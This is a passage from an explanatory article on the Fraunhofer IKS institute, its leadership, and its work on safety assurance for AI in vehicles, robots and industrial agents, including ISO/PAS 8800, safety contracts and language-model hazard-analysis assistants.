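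Researchers have since extended this approach. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) deals with arguments whose strength changes while a system is in use. *CUBICS* (2026), which cites both 2024 papers, deals with estimating a model's performance separately for each situation.

### "Closing the gaps"

Burton also thought engineers could not solve the problem alone. In his 2022 talk, he cited the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car did not correctly detect the pedestrian, and the safety driver did not notice that it was failing. Uber had not supervised its drivers adequately, and regulators had not made clear who was accountable for safety.

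In *Closing the gaps* (2023), a white paper on automated driving, Burton and McDermid turned this into a general model with three layers: technology and its users, management, and regulation. They argued that each layer needs a way to detect when its assumptions have become wrong and to respond. A car can adapt to a risk it detects. Its manufacturer can monitor how often human operators intervene, and restrict where the car drives if interventions become more frequent. A regulator can compare actual accidents with the predicted risk and change the rules.

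They proposed that regulators consider how difficult a task is before approving a system. Recognising traffic signs for a speed warning, for example, leaves much less uncertainty than recognising pedestrians in a city. Where no suitable standard exists, a manufacturer could limit the system enough for existing standards to apply, or show that its own measures are equally safe. If it can do neither, they wrote, regulators should prohibit the system.

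The white paper also raised a difficulty for Trapp's work on resilience. If engineers can define in advance when a car should adapt, they could instead build the car to handle those situations. The car would then be robust against known problems but not resilient against unforeseen ones. A separate managing system helps only if it can detect things the main system cannot. Burton and McDermid still thought one could be useful, for instance to limit a function when its safety is in doubt, but they thought this problem would be difficult to avoid in very complex systems.

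They left important parts of their proposal to future research. They had no agreed measure of task difficulty and could not yet say which early signs would reliably warn a regulator before accidents happened. They also limited the proposal to AI that performs specific tasks within a well-defined context. This excludes cars in which a single learned system handles everything from the camera image to the steering.

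### The ISO specification on AI in cars

Burton influenced industry more directly through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). He convened its working group on safety and AI for road vehicles and led the project to write the group's first document, ISO/PAS 8800, according to the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024). He was already leading the group while at IKS.

ISO published the 172-page *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* in December 2024, after Burton had left the institute. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It covers inadequate AI outputs as well as hardware and software faults, and describes properties that engineers can use to argue that a system poses no unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

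This standard is close to Burton's own research, although many people worked on it and his share is hard to determine. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can produce faster than a full international standard. Burton and McDermid had recommended such documents to keep up with new technology. ISO marked this one for revision on 10 February 2026, and the 2024 edition remains available. It is unclear whether Burton is leading the revision.

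### The move to York

Exactly when Burton left IKS is uncertain. The paper he and Herd presented in April 2024 still listed him at the institute, but authors usually submit such papers months in advance. York introduced him as its Chair of Systems Safety on 4 July 2024, and the paper with Herd and Zacchi that September listed him at York. IKS now lists him as a former scientific director. Neither institution appears to have published a reason for the move.

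Burton continued to work with his former colleagues. Fraunhofer IKS's *Machine Learning Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* describes the research on Subjective Logic as a joint project with him at York.

At York he is also business director of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the successor to the programme in which he had been a fellow. The centre is a £10 million partnership between the university and Lloyd's Register Foundation, according to the foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*. His job is to help companies apply the centre's research, and he has described working with multinationals, start-ups and regulators. He is also on York's railway safety team, which works on driverless trains and on detecting objects on the track, according to the University of York's *Safety Assurance*.

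Burton's public comments on more powerful AI have become somewhat more cautious. When he arrived at IKS, Hengl asked him whether people were right to worry about AI safety. He said they were partly right, but that the issue was not Hollywood scenarios with "hyperintelligent robots ruling over humans". The 2023 white paper excluded artificial general intelligence because it would need much more research and public debate. In the York profile of July 2024, Burton said that safe AI was not only about runaway superintelligent systems, a subject he associated with "more dystopian minded" researchers, but added that "we should not underestimate this risk either". He still focused mostly on AI that can physically harm people now, in places such as cars and hospitals.

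## The deputy director, the department heads and the present research agenda

Nobody at IKS now holds Burton's old title. Trapp and a deputy director, Reinhard Stolle, manage the institute, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Institute management*. Stolle did research at the University of Colorado, Stanford and the Xerox PARC computing laboratory, then worked on AI and autonomous driving at companies including BMW and Argo AI. He has headed the institute's Mobility business unit since December 2023, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Dr. Reinhard Stolle*.

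### The five departments

In January 2026, Fraunhofer IKS's *Team* listed five department heads, including Núria Mata, who runs Mobility. She spent 20 years at ETAS, a Bosch company that makes tools for car software, before joining IKS in October 2021, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Dr.-Ing. Núria Mata*. One of her department's projects, AutoDevSafeOps, dealt with installing new driving functions in cars over the air. Trapp's plan to release a limited system and extend it step by step depends on such updates being safe.

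Gereon Weiß, who was at ESK before Trapp came, heads Automation Systems. His department works on AI agents for factories, including one that writes code for the controllers of production machines. Karsten Roscher heads Industrial Sensors, which works on detecting people near robots. A robot that can reliably detect people does not have to work behind a fence. According to Fraunhofer IKS, the institute and its sister institute IGCV developed person detection for workplaces that people share with robots in the PROTECT project.

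Katie Fitch has headed the health department since November 2024 (Fraunhofer IKS, *The interaction between research and industry inspires me*). She has a doctorate in mechanical engineering from Princeton and worked for a medical technology start-up (Fraunhofer IKS, *Dr. Katie Fitch*). In the AI Cardiology project, the institute and the university heart centre in Freiburg analyse electrocardiograms to find people at risk of heart disease before they have symptoms.

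Jeanette Miriam Lorenz heads Quantum Computing, the least closely connected to safety of the five fields. Its researchers develop software that translates industrial problems into suitable algorithms and combines conventional with quantum methods. Lorenz has warned against treating quantum computers as suited to every optimisation problem.

In November 2026, *Authors* in Fraunhofer IKS's magazine still listed Lorenz, Mata, Roscher and Weiß as department heads, although some departments had longer names, such as "Quantum-enhanced AI". It also listed a programme manager for defence, Nikolai Ginthör. Fitch was not listed, but the page covers only people who write for the magazine, so her absence is not evidence about her post.

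### Who took over safety assurance

Burton had directed research strategy across all the institute's departments. IKS does not appear to have named a successor. IKS now offers safety assurance mainly as a service for the mobility industry, with Stolle as the contact, according to the institute's *Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS*.

The service covers much of what Burton worked on. In *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions*, Fraunhofer IKS offers to build safety cases that follow ISO/PAS 8800, calculate how much confidence the evidence justifies, and update the argument with data from cars in use. The magazine still lists Burton's co-authors Benjamin Herd and João-Vitor Zacchi as researchers. Stolle therefore seems to have taken over the business side of safety assurance, while Burton's former colleagues continue the research.

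The departments also have more commercial names than in Burton's time. When Mata arrived, Fraunhofer IKS called her new department "Cognitive Software Systems Engineering", after its method. The present name refers to its market. The institute still describes her research in almost the same words, as the design of software that perceives its surroundings, predicts changes and adapts safely, so her department's new name is weak evidence of a new direction.

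### The safety envelope for Hitachi's robot arm

The AI Safety Envelope around Hitachi's simulated robot arm is an example of how IKS designs protection for an AI component it cannot fully trust. The arm was trained by trial and error, which does not guarantee how it will behave.

The engineers started with a general list of things that can go wrong with AI and worked out which of them could affect this arm. They followed ISO 31000, a risk management standard for any kind of organisation. For each remaining risk, they chose a countermeasure that works while the arm is running. Fraunhofer IKS sorts these measures into self-protection, self-monitoring and self-checking. In such a design, one measure could reject implausible sensor readings, another could detect situations unlike those in training, and another could check planned movements for collisions.

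The team measured how many of the 10,000 test scenarios ended safely and how many the arm completed successfully, because an arm that never moves would be safe but complete no tasks. In an invented example, the arm alone hits the worker in 500 scenarios and finishes its task in the other 9,500. The envelope stops it in 450 of the dangerous scenarios but also in 300 harmless ones, so the safe share rises from 95 to 99.5 percent and the successful share falls from 95 to 92 percent. A factory can calculate the cost of the lost 3 points, but whether it may accept the remaining 50 collisions is a safety question that also depends on how closely the simulated worker resembles a real one.

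Satoshi Otsuka, a chief researcher at the customer, Hitachi, praised "substantial improvements in safety rates" and said the company wanted to use the results in other safety-critical areas. However, the tests did not involve a real robot. Hitachi and IKS also used simulation to investigate whether sensors installed in a warehouse would make automated forklifts safer.

### Safe AI Engineering

Carmakers have a harder version of this problem because they have to convince an approval authority as well as a customer. Safe AI Engineering, a German project, aims to give them a common method for doing so. It has 24 partners, including Bosch, Mercedes-Benz and Porsche, and a budget of 34.5 million euros, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*. The German car industry association initiated the project, and the federal economics ministry funds it. It runs from March 2025 to February 2028.

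The partners are developing the method on one AI function, pedestrian detection, and testing it in three increasingly complex use cases with real and synthetic data. IKS co-leads the work on the formal basis of the safety argument. Its researchers derive requirements and acceptance criteria from the standards and write them as "design contracts" for single components and for the whole function. They also want to calculate how far the system fulfils each contract and how much confidence to place in the argument.

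An example shows why they need contracts at both levels. Suppose a car's pedestrian function consists of a detector, which finds people in each image, and a tracker, which follows them from image to image. If the detector breaks its contract in at most 1 percent of cases and the tracker in at most 0.5 percent, at least one of them fails in no more than 1.5 percent of cases. The whole function then works in at least 98.5 percent of cases, provided it works whenever both components do. An engineer who improves the detector can update one figure without starting the argument again. The calculation fails if the contracts are incompatible, such as when the tracker's contract assumes 30 images a second and the detector delivers only 10.

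IKS also contributes APIKS, a software platform that lets engineers connect a new AI function to a simulated car and test it in virtual traffic before installing it in hardware. IKS has described the design of its contribution but given no test results. The project builds on AI Assurance, an earlier industry project in which IKS also worked on safety arguments for automated cars.

### Language models as assistants for safety engineers

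Safety arguments take skilled people a long time to write, and complex systems with frequent updates need more of them. In *Mind the Economic Safety Gap*, IKS researchers Kreutz, Drabek and Beck describe the gap between what companies can build and what they can show to be safe. For example, a small manufacturer might be able to afford a fast robot that works without a fence, but not the customised risk assessment it needs. The researchers argue that slowing innovation would waste useful technology and that accepting less safety would hardly be possible in the regulated European market. Their remaining option is to make safety engineering faster, partly with generative AI.

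The institute's first design for this was the Safety Companion, an assistant based on a large language model. Trapp told Hengl in *We combine the strengths of GPT with those of established safety tools* that a chatbot's answers can be inconsistent or completely wrong, and that checking them can create more work than it saves. The Companion therefore passes critical calculations to conventional tools. Trapp wanted it to work out which safety evidence engineers have to renew after a software update.

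Geissler, Roscher and Trapp (2024) explain the method in *Concept-Guided LLM Agents for Human-AI Safety Codesign*. The engineer first supplies a model of the system that lists its components, their connections and the rules by which faults spread. In the example, a simplified self-driving car, the image processor fails if at least two of the three cameras fail. A program turns this model into plain lists. The researchers found that a language model reads these lists more accurately than the original file.

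When the engineer asks a question, the language model makes a series of small decisions, each time choosing the best match from two to four predefined options. The first decision is whether the engineer wants a general answer about safety, an analysis of the system, a suggestion for making it more tolerant of faults, or something else. About ten sample questions for each option guide the choice. The final choice determines which conventional function runs, such as one that finds every component whose failure alone would bring down the system. The language model then puts the result into words. The researchers chose this design because a model that could pick freely among many tools often picked the wrong one.

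The researchers tried it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now long-outdated language model. When asked what would happen if two radars and a motion sensor failed, the assistant correctly added that the signal processor would fail too. To make the car safer, it suggested duplicating the component that combines the sensor data. The researchers reported that it chose the right tool in all their examples, but they published only five selected questions and no error rate.

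One of the published answers shows why an engineer also has to check the wording. The function for finding the "critical path" searches for the shortest route through the system, but the assistant described the result as the components with "the longest duration in terms of time". The language model seems to have added this explanation itself. The calculation may well have been correct, but an engineer who relied on the text would have misunderstood the result.

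### How an engineer checks the HARA Assistant

The HARA Assistant, also called AS-PHALT, is for an earlier stage of the work, hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which engineers list what could hurt someone and rate each danger. They normally do this in workshops with developers, operators and workplace safety specialists, so the result depends heavily on who attends.

Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* divides the assistant's work into three phases. First, the engineer describes the system, the language model drafts requirements for what the system should do, and the engineer corrects them. The model then proposes hazards in a fixed format, guided by categories from safety standards, and the engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant entries. In the last phase, the model suggests ratings for how severe the harm would be, how often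 people are exposed, how likely the event is and how well they could avoid it. The assistant uses these ratings to calculate a Safety Integrity Level, which determines how strong the countermeasures must be.

The institute has tried its methods on a workplace where a robot arm and a person assemble parts together. A camera watches the area, and the robot pauses while the person works. A language model might, for example, list the danger that the camera misses a hand behind a component. The engineer would then decide whether this could happen and whether the proposed severity is right.

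Engineers who review a model's output in this way are better at finding wrong entries than missing ones. If the model never mentions that the signal light might fail, the engineer sees no reminder of it. Kreutz and colleagues hoped that generative AI would make the analysis more thorough, but the institute's own evaluation has not confirmed this. In an abstract with the same title as the article on the three phases, Fraunhofer IKS reported a test on a limited manufacturing case. A workflow that also gave the model safety documents to consult produced better and more clearly structured hazards than an off-the-shelf language model. The workflow took experts less effort than a workshop, but its list of hazards was less complete than one that experts produced alone.

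Kreutz and colleagues therefore want engineers to stay involved throughout, so that they do not rely too much on the tool. A demonstrator that IKS took to a trade fair in June 2026 suggests a practical way to do this. Visitors marked the hazards they could see in a production scene before comparing them with the AI's list. Engineers who work in this order have an independent list to check the AI's against, but they save less time.

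How much time the assistant saves is uncertain. Kreutz and colleagues thought such tools might shorten safety assurance from months to weeks. In *Do you trust your AI agent?*, Fraunhofer IKS estimated that they could cut hazard analysis alone from weeks to hours, depending on complexity. Neither estimate came with measurements. In *Safety engineering support through generative AI and large language models*, the institute judged that generative AI was not then reliable enough to do these tasks on its own.

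### AI agents and the Playground

IKS now also helps companies make their own AI agents safe. These agents use language models to plan and carry out tasks, such as finding the cause of a production fault. Because an agent makes its own plans, testing the language model in advance is not enough. Fraunhofer IKS's *Trustworthy AI Agents for Industry* recommends defining which data and loads the agent may handle, checking its decisions while it works, switching to conventional software if a check fails, and passing unclear cases to a person. This is much the same approach as the envelope around the robot arm.

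The institute says that companies can replace the language model without having the system certified again, because the safety argument concerns the process around the model. This seems too optimistic as a general rule. If a check catches 99 percent of dangerous decisions and a new model makes ten times as many, ten times as many will get through. The new model may also make errors that the check was not designed to catch. A company would at least have to show that its checks work as well with the new model as with the old one.

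Companies can try some of these tools on the Playground, a website with prototypes that include the HARA Assistant, a person detector and Robuscope, which analyses how reliable an AI model is. In Hengl's *We wanted to open up a kind of window into our research*, Trapp said that customers usually saw the institute's work only once it was fairly mature. He also said that about 200 publications on safety and AI appear every day, too many for managers to follow, and that trying a prototype is a quicker way to decide whether an idea is useful. He added that all the developments on the site came from partnerships with businesses, which helped the institute learn what industry needed.

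### How far the leaders shaped the agenda

Trapp's remark suggests that customers choose many of the topics. To judge how much the leaders contributed, it helps to ask whether a theme existed before they arrived, whether they wrote the work on it themselves, and whether it continued after they left.

Burton's influence is the easiest to see. He had proposed the safety contract before he joined IKS, and he developed it there with Herd. The institute later used contracts and calculated confidence in Safe AI Engineering, which began after he had moved to York. Trapp had worked on safety for years, and IKS researchers had published on uncertainty in AI perception in 2019, so safety assurance was not new to the institute. Burton contributed a particular way of arguing for safety. Carmakers' need to follow ISO/PAS 8800 might have led the institute to similar work without him, but he also led the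 writing of that document.

Trapp is still the director, so nobody can yet tell which of his themes IKS would keep after he left. The institute names the 2018 paper he wrote with Weiß and others as the basis of the Hitachi envelope, and this is good evidence that he helped shape the envelope. However, Weiß was the paper's first author, and ESK had already designed vehicle software that rearranges itself after a fault. The envelope therefore draws a good deal on skills the institute already had when Trapp arrived. His main contribution was probably to combine them with the safety analysis he knew from IESE.

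Trapp seems to have influenced how the institute used language models more than whether it used them. He co-wrote the paper on the Companion, which suggests that further development could use a method for linking system and safety models that he and Dominik Domis had published in 2008. But ChatGPT had made language models an obvious subject for engineers everywhere, and public money was available. The Bavarian economics ministry paid for both the Companion paper and the work of Kreutz and colleagues from a grant for developing the institute's themes, which was broad enough to leave the choice of topic largely to the institute's researchers. Bavaria and the EU also fund a 30-million-euro project with a narrower purpose, generative AI for signal processing, in which IKS works on safety-critical uses, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Digital Signal Processing Using Generative Artificial Intelligence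 (DSgenAI)*.

The institute's work on quantum computing and defence is harder to trace to Trapp's or Burton's ideas. IKS has taken part in a Bavarian competence centre for quantum security and data science, and it showed quantum applications to the federal and state ministers at the opening of its building in October 2026. According to Fraunhofer IKS, both ministers spoke of technological sovereignty and competitiveness. These aims explain an interest in quantum computers better than the problem of proving a car safe does. In its magazine in February 2026, the institute justified its work on defence software by citing geopolitical tensions and the industry's need for faster development. Trapp's earlier work on safe updates is useful for that, but the demand came from outside the institute.
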